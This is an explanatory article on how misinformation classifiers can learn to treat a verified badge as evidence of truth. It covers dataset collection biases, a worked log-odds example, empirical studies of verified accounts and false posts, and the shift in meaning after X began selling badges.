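# Misinformation classifiers that trust verified accounts, and whether more varied training examples help

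## What do misinformation classifiers know about the account behind a post?

A misinformation classifier, also called a detector, is a program that learns from labelled posts to predict whether a new post is false. Many classifiers receive both the post and facts about the account that published it, such as how many followers the account has, how old it is, and whether the platform has given it a verified badge.

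An invented case shows how the badge can mislead a classifier. An account with a badge posts, "Officials have found a toxin in the city's tap water." The claim is false, but the classifier rates it true and lets it through. An hour later, an otherwise identical account without a badge posts the same sentence, and the classifier flags it. The facts and the wording are the same, so the badge must have changed the rating.

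Official accounts sometimes carry false posts. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced two explosions at the White House. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2018) recount in *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs*, a survey of the field, that the rumour reached millions of users and stock prices plunged before the correction spread. They do not say how any classifier rated the post.

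An obvious remedy is to add training examples of true posts from unverified accounts and especially false posts from verified ones. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the badge and test this remedy. The evidence comes instead from a worked numerical example, studies of verified accounts, and experiments on other misleading cues, which deserve different levels of confidence.

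### How a classifier learns from labelled posts

Cao and colleagues define the task as learning a function that returns 1 if authoritative sources have confirmed a story as false, and 0 otherwise. Developers first turn each post into features, which are measurable properties a program can process. For example, a badge becomes a 1 and its absence a 0. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers test the classifier on posts they kept out of training and count the errors.

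That last step is weaker than it sounds, because the test posts often come from the same collection as the training posts. In *Explainable Rumor Detection Using Inter and Intra-Feature Attention Networks*, Chen, Wang and Subbalakshmi (2020) used four-fifths of a set of Twitter conversations about five breaking news events for training and the rest for testing. If verified accounts happened to be mostly right about those events, they would be mostly right in both portions, and a classifier that relied on them would score better on the test. One of the two datasets that Azri, Favre and colleagues (2023) used in *Rumor Classification through a Multimodal Fusion Framework and Ensemble Learning* provides a harder test because its test posts concern a separate batch of events, though all the posts still come from Twitter.

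The features fall into three kinds:

- **Text and images.** These include the length of a post, its emotional words and question marks, a numerical summary of its meaning from a language model, and scores for how degraded an attached picture looks.
- **Account metadata.** These are facts about the poster and not the post: verified status, follower count, account age and so on.
- **The pattern of sharing.** Here developers count reposts and measure the tree that they form, for instance how many steps a message travels from its source.

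Developers have good reason to want account metadata because it can help them catch false posts early, while they are still worth stopping. A post that is one minute old has hardly any reposts to measure, but the account behind it may have years of history. Cao and colleagues cite work by Kwon and others which found that language and account features suit the early stage of a rumour, while the structure and timing of its spread become useful later.

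### Verified status as an input, from 2010 to 2025

Later detectors repeatedly draw on the feature list in *Information Credibility on Twitter* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2011). Its classifier judged whole topics rather than single tweets, so it represented the verified badge as the fraction of a topic's tweets that came from verified accounts. It reached 86% accuracy on topics split almost evenly between two classes. A version that used only seven features of the accounts and their connections reached about 73%.

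The classifier, though, predicted whether people believed a topic. Castillo and colleagues paid online workers to read ten tweets per topic and rate the topic as almost certainly true, likely to be false or almost certainly false, or say they were undecided. A topic got its label when five of seven workers agreed. No fact-checker was involved. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict what strangers find credible, which may not be true.

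In that study, the researchers ran an automatic search for the most useful features. It kept 15, among them the authors' average account age, post count and follower count, but left out the share of verified authors. Two years later, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete redesigned the experiment in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, and the 16 features they selected also left it out. Accuracy on credibility fell to about 62% in the new design, but they had changed the data selection, learning methods and validation together, so the drop cannot be traced to any one change. The later paper also mentions a 2010 system for Arabic-language news on Twitter that used verified status, so the idea is older than the 2011 study.

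The 2018 survey by Cao and colleagues lists "the ratio of verified users" as an example of a standard feature describing the group of people who spread a story.

The strongest sign of a classifier relying on verified status comes from Chen and colleagues, who built a neural network with three branches, one for the meaning of the messages, one for linguistic measurements and one for account metadata. The account branch received seven fields for the original poster and for everyone who replied. The network assigns attention weights, numbers that set how much each input contributes to a decision, and the researchers used these to rank the fields. Verified status and follower count ranked highest among the account fields, in both right and wrong decisions. In one conversation about the police shooting in Ferguson, verified status received 60% of the weight within the account branch. That branch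 received 24.5% of the weight overall, so verified status accounted for roughly 15% of the total.

I would not build much on that figure alone.

An attention weight shows how much a field counted, but not whether it pushed the verdict towards true or false, and a single conversation is limited evidence. The account branch was also a weak predictor. Alone, it got 53.9% of cases right, compared with 51.1% for answering "true" every time.

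Azri and colleagues, by contrast, included verified status as a candidate feature, but their selection procedure discarded it on both datasets. It kept follower counts and the number of public lists that include the account. In *What sets Verified Users apart?*, Paul, Khattar and colleagues trained models on profile data and a year of tweets to predict whether an account was verified. The models separated verified from unverified accounts almost perfectly, and list membership was among the best predictors. A classifier without the verification field may therefore still get much of the same information from other fields, though one that handles a single post at a time has far less data than these models had.

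*A Social Media Misinformation Detection Model Integrating Semantic and Twitter Features* (Peng, Lin and Han, 2025), an entry in a shared task on posts about the war in Ukraine, combines a modern language model with 24 hand-made features, seven of them about the account. The false and accurate training posts came with different fields, and the team filled in any missing yes-or-no field with "False". This is worrying because, if verified status was missing from the false posts, all of them entered training as unverified, even any from verified accounts. The team does not report which fields were missing, so this may not have happened.

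The account fields in each work were as follows.

| Year | Work | Account fields | Role of verified status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Castillo and colleagues | Account age, posts, followers, accounts followed, verified status, has a profile description, has a homepage link | Offered, not among the 15 selected features |
| 2018 | Cao and colleagues (survey) | Registration time, age, gender, occupation, followers, accounts followed, posts, posting software, location; for groups, share of verified users and average number of accounts followed | Listed as a group feature |
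| 2020 | Chen and colleagues | Followers, accounts followed, favourites, account age, verified status, location, whether the user follows others | Among the most influential account fields |
| 2023 | Azri and colleagues | Followers, accounts followed, ratio of the two, posts, times listed, tweets liked, homepage link, profile image, verified status | Offered, discarded on both datasets |
| 2025 | Peng and colleagues | Verified status, followers, accounts followed, ratio of the two, posts, account age, length of profile description | Used, influence not reported |

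### What the badge was meant to certify

Under the older schemes, a badge answered the question of who was speaking. Twitter's definition in the late 2010s was that "an account of public interest is authentic": the person or organisation named on the account really ran it, and was prominent enough for impersonation to be a concern. The platform did not check the owner's honesty, still less each post. Twitter conceded in 2017 that people nevertheless took the badge for an endorsement. (Platforms have since sold badges, which changes what the mark certifies.)

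*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments, with 748 and 2,041 participants, that tested whether readers make that mistake. In the larger one, each person saw a single mock tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about bacteria in soda fountains, with a check mark, the words "Verified account", or neither. Without mentioning the badge, the researchers asked whether the tweet would change what the person did, such as eating at the restaurant.

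The badge made no significant difference. Of those who saw the check mark, 53.1% said they were more likely to act on the tweet, against 51.2% of those who saw no mark. The odds ratio was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.31, so the badge could have a modest effect but not a large one. Only 1.4% of participants mentioned the badge when explaining their answer, and about three-quarters knew what it meant.

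An earlier study by Morris and colleagues suggested that the badge does matter, but it asked people directly which features they considered, and people may name a badge as important without acting on it. Participants in the study by Vaidya and colleagues also rated the badge as more important once the researchers had drawn attention to it. The null result came from fictional accounts and deliberately bland topics, so it doesn't show what effect a badge has next to a famous name or a partisan claim.

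A classifier has no definition of the verification badge. In training, it receives the badge as a 1 or a 0, along with each post's label. If posts with the badge are mostly true, training will tend to make the classifier treat the badge as evidence of truth.

### When the badge and the truth come apart

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where the classifier is used. It becomes a shortcut when a model learns to use it in place of the intended task. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation between the verification badge and the label, but a classifier trained on it won't necessarily learn the shortcut.

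A shortcut can go unnoticed until there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, hackers might take over several official accounts, or the platform might change who can have a badge, and the classifier would still apply the pattern it learned in training.

Posts fall into four groups, depending on whether the account is verified and whether the post is true. The table shows how a classifier would label each group if it used only the badge.

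| | The post is true | The post is false |
|---|---|---|
| Verified account | Correctly passed | Wrongly passed |
| Unverified account | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged |

Real classifiers also weigh the text, so they would not make these errors every time, but relying on the badge makes both more likely. The tap-water case shows the first error, accepting a false post from a verified account. The opposite error, rejecting a true post from an unverified account, can also harm people. Castillo and colleagues describe how Twitter users correctly reported a tsunami at Iloca and Duao after the 2010 Chilean earthquake, while government authorities at first ignored it. A classifier that favoured official voices could have suppressed those reports.

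Average accuracy can hide both errors when the groups differ in size. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handles worst. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of the posts in each of three groups and 40% in the fourth, its worst-group accuracy is 40%, however rare the fourth group is.

Peng and colleagues report a weighted F1 score of 0.97 for the 2025 system on their first test set. A perfect score is 1, and each class counts in proportion to its size. This average is misleading because the system caught only 43% of the misinformation, and only 16% of the posts it flagged were misinformation. About 1% of the posts in their validation data were false, and with that proportion a program that called every post accurate would score about 0.98. They do not break the results down by badge, so the detection rate for false posts from verified accounts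 could be much lower than 43%.

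## How does a classifier learn to trust a verified badge?

In training data, posts from verified accounts may be true more often than other posts because those accounts are more truthful, but the way researchers collect posts can also create or exaggerate the difference. From this difference, the classifier learns a numerical weight for the badge, and using that weight raises its score on the usual accuracy test.

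### Where researchers find true posts

False posts are fairly easy to collect because fact-checkers and platforms publish lists of them. There are no such lists of ordinary true posts, so researchers often collect those from accounts they already trust.

*Cross-SEAN* (2021) introduced a collection of tweets about COVID-19 and labelled those from government health organisations as genuine, on the grounds that "the genuineness of news correlates to the credibility of the source". These tweets make up most of the genuine class. A classifier that learned to treat every tweet from an official account as true would have recovered the labelling rule. Testing could not expose the mistake, because a false tweet from a health ministry would also be labelled genuine in the test set.

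*Fighting an Infodemic* (2020), another COVID-19 collection, also started from official and verified accounts, but a person then read each tweet and marked it as real if it contained useful information, such as case numbers or vaccine progress. This is closer to checking relevance than accuracy. Common words in the real tweets include "cases", "tests", "reported" and "confirmed", which are typical of official bulletins. A classifier that sees only the text, and not the badge, could therefore still learn to favour tweets that sound official.

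The same pattern appears in research on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. *Fake news propagate differently from real news even at early stages* (2018) compares how 1,701 fake and 492 real stories spread there. Most of the real stories came from official accounts that Weibo had verified, though the researchers picked 51 by hand from unofficial accounts. If few of the fake stories came from verified accounts, a classifier could tell real from fake almost entirely by the badge.

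Labels can also depend on what a platform's users report. *CED* (2018) used known rumours from Weibo's moderation centre, and its non-rumours were ordinary threads that did not appear there as reported rumours. A false post that nobody reported could therefore be labelled a non-rumour. If users or moderators were more lenient with verified accounts, the labels would make those accounts look more reliable than they are, but that leniency is conjecture.

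More careful data collection helps with some of these problems. *False News Detection on Social Media* (2019) used hand-checked real Weibo posts that resembled the false ones in writing style, came from the same period and covered the same or similar events. This makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising topic or tone, but the real and false posts may still come from different kinds of accounts.

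Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, ran into that difficulty with MISBOT, a collection of 11,393 false and 16,416 true Weibo posts. They wanted to avoid entity bias, in which a classifier treats a name or place as a sign of falsehood because it appears mainly in false posts. They used a program to extract 7,445 key phrases from the false posts and dropped those that appeared fewer than ten times or had only one character. They then searched trusted sources for true posts containing the remaining 1,961.

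The search made the true and false posts more alike in subject, but they still came from very different accounts. Eight verified news accounts supplied 8,317 of the true posts, just over half. The other 8,099 were trending posts that were a month old, on the assumption that moderators would have caught any false ones by then. The eight news accounts averaged about 1,000 true posts each, while the false posts came from 5,750 accounts that averaged about two.

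The news accounts have between 3.3 million and 137 million followers, so a classifier could identify them by follower count as easily as by the badge. The badge also partly measures reach, because the red version these accounts carry requires more than 10,000 followers and over 10 million reads in the past 30 days.

Wan and colleagues' own detector reached 95.2% accuracy on MISBOT using text, comments, reposts, images and video. It did not receive the poster's verified status, so its accuracy is not evidence that it learned to trust the badge. The eight newsroom accounts may still have helped it. True posts resembled one another more than false posts did, which the team suggests is because real information follows a pattern, but the newsrooms' house styles could also explain the similarity.

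### Testing on new events

The best-documented case of a correlation between sources and labels comes from *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022), which examined three standard collections. Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain 1,490 and 818 tweets, each labelled as a non-rumour, a true rumour, a false rumour or an unverified rumour. "Unverified" here describes the story, not the account. The paper also used 973 tweets drawn from the third collection, PHEME, with the same four labels.

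Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several earlier collections with news events from verified media accounts to balance the labels. As a result, all the tweets from some sources had the same label. In Twitter16, every tweet from one of the earlier collections was a true rumour, and those tweets also spread unusually fast and drew fewer replies and reposts. If the media accounts mostly supplied non-rumours and true rumours, as one might expect of mainstream news, a verified badge would also help predict the label.

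Wu and Hooi found two further problems. The builders had searched for tweets by keyword and given every tweet about an event the same label. Twitter15 has 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled true, and 78 contain his name. When researchers split the tweets at random, some land in training and some in the test, so "paul walker" reliably predicts the label "true" in both. Labelling whole events also mislabelled some tweets. One linked to an authentic Reuters photograph connected with flight MH17 but was labelled false because its keywords matched a debunked claim about a fabricated image.

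To see how much these cues mattered, Wu and Hooi retrained eight existing methods and tested them on events absent from the training data. The best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. On Twitter15 it fell from 89.2% to 42.8%, and on PHEME from 69.2% to 43.4%. Guessing among four nearly equal classes would give about 25%. (Each figure is the best score under that condition, so a pair need not belong to the same method.)

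That collapse is strong evidence that detectors lean on cues from particular events. It doesn't isolate the badge, or even the source.

In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on sources, Wu and Hooi trained a simple classifier on only two numbers: how many replies and reposts a tweet received, and how long they kept coming. On new events it scored 55.6% on Twitter16, more than any of the eight methods, and 44.2% on Twitter15. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it scored 26.9%, close to guessing. The two numbers evidently still reflected a tweet's source when the events were new. A badge could mark a media account far more directly than a count of replies does.

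Other researchers have confirmed that these benchmarks are too easy. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, in *It's about Time*, found that random splits can significantly overestimate performance compared with training on older posts and testing on newer ones. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 datasets and checked many of them for labels that a program could predict from common words or from dates. Twitter15 and Twitter16 failed both checks. The team did not run a similar check on accounts, so the survey doesn't show how common the badge correlation is.

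Wu and Hooi's remedy, Publisher Style Aggregation, gives the classifier more information about a post's publisher. It imitates a fact-checker who reads through the publisher's homepage. The method combines the text of the publisher's available posts, condenses it into a summary of the publisher's style, and adds that summary to the classifier's representation of the post being checked. On new events, the best version beat the best existing method by 19.0 percentage points on Twitter15, 20.6 on Twitter16 and 2.9 on PHEME.

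Part of that gain may come from another shortcut, in which the model recognises a publisher and repeats its usual label. A model could learn to do this because most publishers in Twitter15 have posts with only one label, and Wu and Hooi separated the training and test data by event but not by publisher. The small gain on PHEME is consistent with this, but it could also be because PHEME has only nine events, which gives a model less variety to learn from.

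The method transferred between datasets. After training on Twitter15, it scored 64.0% on Twitter16, compared with 46.6% for the same text classifier without the publisher summary. But the two datasets were built in much the same way, so this is a fairly easy test. The publisher summary could fail in the same way as a badge when hackers take over a reliable account, because the account's earlier posts would still look reliable.

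### How training turns the pattern into a weight

An invented training set illustrates how a classifier learns from a correlation between verified badges and true posts. It has 5,000 true and 5,000 false posts, and verified accounts wrote 2,000 of the true posts and 100 of the false ones. These numbers do not estimate how often real verified accounts post falsehoods.

| | True posts | False posts |
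|---|---|---|
| Verified account | 2,000 | 100 |
| Unverified account | 3,000 | 4,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The badge appears on 40% of the true posts and 2% of the false ones, so it is twenty times as common on true posts. Seeing the badge multiplies the odds that a post is true by twenty, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Classifiers often work with the logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, because separate pieces of evidence can then simply add up. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive values favour "true". The badge weight is the amount that the presence of the badge adds:

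badge weight = ln(share of true posts with a badge ÷ share of false posts with a badge) = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.0

A missing badge counts slightly against a post. It contributes ln(0.60 ÷ 0.98), or about −0.5.

Now return to the false claim about a toxin in the tap water. Suppose its text contributes −2.0, which means that such wording is about seven times as common among false posts as among true ones. True and false posts are equally numerous, so the starting log-odds are zero. The formula P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−log-odds</sup>) converts the total into a probability:

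- **With the badge:** −2.0 + 3.0 = 1.0, so P(true) is 0.73 and the post passes.
- **Without the badge:** −2.0 − 0.5 = −2.5, so P(true) is 0.08 and the classifier flags it.

With these numbers, the classifier flags a verified post only if its text is more than twenty times as common among false posts as among true ones. An unverified post with neutral text gets a P(true) of only 0.38, so the classifier flags it because it has no badge.

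Training brings the classifier to the same number by correcting its errors, without being given the formula. Consider a classifier that sees only the badge and starts by giving every verified post a probability of 0.5. Each true verified post pushes the badge's score up, and each false one pushes it down, with a strength equal to the gap between the prediction and the right answer. At first that gap is 0.5 for every post, so the 2,000 true posts push up with a combined strength of 1,000 and the 100 false posts push down with a combined strength of 50.

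As the score rises, true posts push it up less because their predictions have improved, while false posts push it down more. When the log-odds reach 3.0, the predicted probability that a post is true is about 0.95. The error is then about 0.05 on each true post and 0.95 on each false one. These errors add up to roughly 95 for each group, so the score stops changing.

The badge's weight depends heavily on the rarest group, false posts from verified accounts. Suppose the researchers mislabelled half of the 100 such posts as true. Only 50 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong, but the weight would rise from 3.0 to 3.7, and the badge would multiply the odds of truth by about forty instead of twenty. By the same arithmetic, adding false posts from verified accounts should lower the weight.

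### Why ordinary testing hides the problem

If the test set has the same proportions as the invented training set, false posts from verified accounts make up 1% of it. A classifier that gets all of them wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy.

A classifier that trusts the badge may even be more accurate than one that ignores it. For example, two classifiers might be tested on 10,000 such posts. One uses only the text and is right 80% of the time in every group. The other passes every post from a verified account and judges the rest by their text, also with 80% accuracy.

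| Group | Number of posts | Correct using text only | Correct when every verified post passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, verified | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| False, verified | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| True, unverified | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| False, unverified | 4,900 | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| All posts | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,320 |

The second classifier catches no false posts from verified accounts, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still choose it, because its overall accuracy is 83.2%, compared with 80% for the first classifier.

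The second classifier's advantage depends on verified posts staying mostly true. If half of the 2,100 verified posts were false, it would classify 1,050 of them correctly instead of 2,000, and its overall accuracy would drop to 73.7%, while the text-only classifier would stay at 80%. Testing on new events, as Wu and Hooi did, might not reveal this problem, because verified accounts could be just as reliable in those events.

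### Why neural networks favour the badge over the text

The arithmetic so far has ignored that a neural network can use the badge more easily than the text. The badge has the same form in every post. To use the text, the network must combine many words through several layers of calculation, and it may have to learn some of those combinations from scratch. Networks tend to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label, which researchers call simplicity bias. A closely related idea is extractability, which is how easily a network can recover a feature from its input, and the badge needs almost no extraction.

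Suppose the phrase "share before they delete this" appears in 500 false posts and 100 true ones in the invented training set. It is a useful warning sign, but the badge has a head start. At the start of training, the phrase's pushes add up to a net strength of only 200, compared with 950 for the badge. The network would also treat the same warning in different words as a separate phrase, unless it had learned that the two have similar meanings.

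Learning the badge first also weakens the training signal for learning from the text. Once the badge alone gives a true verified post a probability of 0.95, the error on that post has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05, so the signal from that post for improving how the network reads text is only a tenth as strong. In a simple classifier that adds up fixed features, this mostly affects training speed, since enough training normally leads to the same weights whichever feature came first. A deep network isn't guaranteed to reach the same weights, and it may never develop a good measure of the text if the badge has already removed most of the errors.

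The text of a claim often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is true. A claim that officials found a toxin in the water, for example, doesn't show whether they did. Thibault and colleagues asked eight experts to judge whether claims from 29 datasets gave enough information to decide if they were true. All eight found that at least half of the claims could not be settled without looking up further evidence. The team warns that tests on such data may pick out "the best shortcut learner". When the text cannot settle the matter, a classifier will find few cues more accurate than a badge that is right 95% of the time.

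Wu and Hooi's tests on new events offer some evidence that simpler models can cope better when cues disappear. Their small network, which used only the average word counts of a tweet and its comments, scored 48.7% on Twitter15, while BERT, a much larger language model, scored 41.0%. Wu and Hooi connect the weakness of large models to work by Sagawa and others on why having more adjustable parameters than the data require can worsen reliance on spurious correlations. However, the two models differed in more than size, because only the small network used the comments.

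None of these experiments tested whether a network favors a badge over text. They make it plausible that a network would rely too much on the badge, but they do not establish how much. Features that are easy to learn are also not always useful. The account branch in Chen and colleagues' network, for example, was weak.

### Where a network departs from the formula

The formula adds the badge's contribution to the text's, which is correct only if the badge and the text are independent once the label is known. Among true posts, for instance, verified and unverified accounts would have to write the same way. They often won't, because a health ministry and a private citizen can report the same fact in very different words.

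When the badge and the text carry some of the same information, adding their separate contributions counts that evidence twice. In an extreme case, every verified post, and no other, is written in the style of an official bulletin. The formula would then give the badge and the style a weight of 3.0 each, for a total of 6.0, although the second clue adds no information. A classifier trained on both together would correct for this. It might give 1.5 to each, or 3.0 to one and zero to the other, and its predictions on the training data would be the same either way.

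How a classifier divides weight between the badge and an official writing style matters when a post has only one of them. If the classifier splits the weight evenly, removing the badge from a post takes away only half of the advantage, because the official style still supplies the rest. A small badge weight therefore does not prove that a classifier treats official and unofficial voices alike.

A network can also give the badge a different weight in different posts. The badge might count heavily for a health warning and hardly at all for celebrity gossip, if the training data had those patterns. The figure of 3.0 would then be at best a rough average, and the network could rely on the badge much more than that for the posts where a mistake does the most harm.

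Large networks can also memorise exceptions. A network might learn to recognise each of the 100 false posts from verified accounts by an unusual detail in its wording, instead of lowering the badge weight. It would then label all 100 correctly in training but still fail to flag the next false post from a verified account.

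## Does a verified badge say anything about whether a post is true?

The badge weight of 3.0 came from invented numbers. No published study appears to have measured it on a fair sample of real posts, but several have counted verified accounts among the people who spread true and false claims. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because the researchers counted different things. One study found that people who spread false news are less likely to have a badge, another found that they are more likely to, and a third found that verified accounts attract a huge share of the reposts.

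### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

In the invented training set, verified accounts wrote 100 of the 5,000 false posts, or 2%. They wrote 2,100 posts altogether, so 4.8% of their posts were false. Suppose users repost each false post from a verified account 30 times and each false post from an unverified account once. The false posts from verified accounts would then get 3,000 of the 7,900 reposts, or 38%.

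All three percentages describe the same posts, so a headline writer could cite the 2% to defend verified accounts or the 38% to blame them.

None of these figures is enough to work out the badge weight, which also depends on the share of true posts that verified accounts wrote. If that share were 2%, the same as for false posts, instead of 40%, the weight would be zero.

The share of verified accounts' posts that are false also depends on how common false posts are overall. Half of the posts in the training set are false. If only 1% of a platform's posts were false, and the badge still appeared on 40% of true posts and 2% of false ones, about one verified post in 2,000 would be false, but the badge weight would still be 3.0.

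The share of reposts helps with the more practical question of how far a false post will spread if the classifier misses it, but it is weak evidence about whether the post is false.

### Who spreads true and false claims

The largest study is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving roughly 3 million people. Each chain carried a story that fact-checking organisations had rated true, false or mixed.

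People who spread false stories were less likely to have a badge than people who spread true ones, but only by 0.4 percentage points. The researchers report this as a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.004. That statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which for a yes-or-no field such as verified status is the difference between two percentages. A difference this small is statistically significant only because the dataset is so large.

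The badge weight that gap implies depends on what share of people had badges. If 5.0% of those who spread true stories were verified, against 4.6% of those who spread false ones, the weight would be about 0.08. If the shares were 1.0% and 0.6%, it would be about 0.5. The study also counted everyone who joined a chain of retweets, whereas a classifier usually looks at the account that wrote the post.

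Singhal, Kumarswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Misinformation Detection on Social Media*, conclude the opposite for tweets about the security of Zoom, the video-call service. They found that accounts posting misinformation were more likely to be verified, but the verified share they report rounds to 3% in both groups. Their test statistic implies a gap of about 0.65 percentage points, for example 3.40% against 2.75%, which would make the badge weight about −0.2.

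Even this small gap is doubtful, because a classifier supplied the labels. The team had labelled a sample of posts by hand and noticed that misinformation tended to come from verified accounts with large audiences. They therefore gave the classifier verified status as an input, trained it on a set with only 36 misinformation tweets, and used it to label the rest. If the classifier learned to associate the badge with misinformation, it helped create the gap that the team later found. Verified status was not among its five most influential features, so the effect may have been slight, but even a slight effect could matter when the gap is this small.

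The same paper has a second dataset without this problem, made up of tweets that accuse particular websites of phishing (tricking visitors into giving up private information). The team checked the websites using security scanners, a public database and manual inspection. About 1% of the accounts that made false accusations had a badge, compared with 2% of those that made correct ones. The difference was not significant, and only 148 accounts made false accusations, so 1% is just one or two accounts.

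Collections of fact-checked posts can make verified accounts look far worse. Shahi, Dirkson and Majchrzak (2020) gathered 1,500 tweets that fact-checkers had rated false or partly false for *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter*. Of the accounts that posted them, 858 were verified, which is 72% or 77% depending on which of the paper's two totals is right. In a background sample of tweets about COVID-19, about 12% of the accounts were verified. Taken at face value, these numbers give a badge weight of roughly −1.8 or −1.9, which would be strong evidence that a verified post is false.

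Figures from fact-checked tweets should not be taken at face value, because fact-checkers concentrate on prominent accounts. They have little reason to investigate a false tweet that nobody has seen. The median account in the fact-checked group had about 74,000 followers, compared with 935 in the background sample.

A fairer comparison takes both the false posts and the others from fact-checkers' articles. Shahi (2025), in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection Using Early Fusion of Linguistic, Visual, and Social Features*, did this with 1,529 tweets with images about COVID-19 and elections. Of the accounts that posted false or partly false tweets, 58% were verified, compared with 55% of the accounts that posted the others. Almost all of the earlier gap disappears, which suggests that it mostly reflected what fact-checkers choose to check. The comparison is still imperfect because the other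 tweets include claims that fact-checkers could not settle.

The table gives rough badge weights based on these results. They are only a guide to size and direction, because the studies counted accounts and a classifier's weights should be based on shares of posts.

| Study | People counted | Verified among those spreading false claims | Verified in the comparison group | Rough badge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
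| Vosoughi and colleagues | Everyone who shared a fact-checked story | 0.4 points lower | 0.4 points higher | Slightly positive |
| Singhal and colleagues, Zoom | Authors of tweets labelled by a classifier | About 3% | About 3% | −0.2 |
| Singhal and colleagues, phishing | Authors of accusations against websites | 1% | 2% | 0.7, not significant |
| Shahi and colleagues | Authors of fact-checked tweets, against a background sample | 72% or 77% | 12% | −1.8 or −1.9 |
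| Shahi | Authors of fact-checked tweets | 58% | 55% | −0.1 |

None of these comparisons comes near a weight of 3.0. This suggests that when a training set produces a weight that large, much of it may come from how researchers collected the posts, for example by taking the true ones from official accounts.

The badge could still be more informative for posts that nobody fact-checks. For example, a study of disputed claims would leave out the hundreds of correct timetable changes that a verified transport authority announces. None of these studies took a random sample of verified accounts' posts and checked how many were false.

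### Why verified accounts matter so much for spread

*The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Yang, Pierri and colleagues, 2020) has the most striking figures on verified accounts, but they measure reach, not accuracy. The team collected English-language pandemic posts from Twitter and Facebook between January and October 2020, then picked out those that linked to any of 674 websites rated poorly for factual reporting.

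Verified accounts made up 1.9% of the accounts that posted such links on Twitter and 4.5% of those on Facebook, but they attracted almost 40% of the retweets and almost 70% of the Facebook reshares. On average, a verified account attracted more than 30 times as many retweets of these links as an unverified one, and more than 40 times as many reshares on Facebook.

Verified accounts tend to have large audiences, so they probably attract a large share of the reposts of accurate material too. The figures are therefore not a reason for a classifier to treat a badge as a sign that a post is false. The Facebook data also favoured large pages and groups, which may have inflated the verified share there.

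Many of the verified accounts belonged to the unreliable websites themselves. Among the 23 such sites most popular on both platforms, 71% of the official Twitter accounts and 65% of the official Facebook pages had a badge. The official Facebook page of *The Gateway Pundit*, a site on the low-credibility list, attracted 68% of all reshares of links to that site. The page had a badge, which correctly identified it as belonging to *The Gateway Pundit*.

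### What happened when X began selling badges

All the figures so far describe badges from before late 2022. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, the company began giving a badge to anyone who paid for a subscription (Scottish Legal News, *X fined €120 million for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*). According to an X help page, the blue checkmark now means that an account has an active subscription and meets the eligibility rules, but "does not mean that the account has been ID verified".

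The meaning of the "verified" column in researchers' Twitter datasets depends on when the data was collected. In a 2019 dataset, a 1 means that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a prominent account, but in a 2024 dataset it may mean only that somebody paid. The meaning of a 0 changed too, because in April 2023 the company began removing old badges from accounts that had not subscribed. A newspaper could therefore go from 1 to 0 without any change in its reporting.

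It also matters when researchers download the account data. They often share only tweet IDs, which other teams use later to fetch the posts and account details. A team that did this in 2024 for tweets from 2020 could attach an account's new paid status to a post from the old scheme. X's data service has a field for verification type, which can distinguish subscribers from businesses and governments, but older datasets lack it.

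The visible badge does not show everyone who pays. AFP's *X lets users hide once-vaunted Twitter blue check; Musk offers legal aid* (2023) reports that subscribers gained the option to hide it. A researcher who read badges from profile pages would record accounts with hidden badges as unverified.

Measurements of false posts from paid accounts are scarce. The best known comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In October 2023, it examined the 250 posts on X that got the most engagement while promoting any of ten false or unsubstantiated claims about the Israel-Hamas war. Verified accounts had published 186 of them, or 74%.

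That is a large share, but NewsGuard looked only at the most popular false posts. Subscribers might account for a similar share of the most popular true ones, especially if X shows their posts to more people. Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue in *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that the real danger of the checkmark is how X's algorithm treats it. The 74% is therefore good evidence that a paid badge doesn't guarantee truth, but it cannot show whether the badge weight is positive or negative.

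### The European Commission's decision on the checkmark

The European Commission found that X's new badge misled users, in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for this and two other breaches, as Bellissens recounts in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The other two concerned X's public record of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

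The Commission's ruling on the checkmark is about identity and deceptive design. The Commission was concerned that users might mistake a paying stranger for someone whose identity had been verified, and fall for a scam. It did not rule on whether subscribers post more falsehoods.

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026) reports that X submitted proposals in March 2026 and that the Commission said it would assess them. To viewers in the European Economic Area, X now describes users with the checkmark as "Premium" instead of "verified", a change it calls "business as usual".

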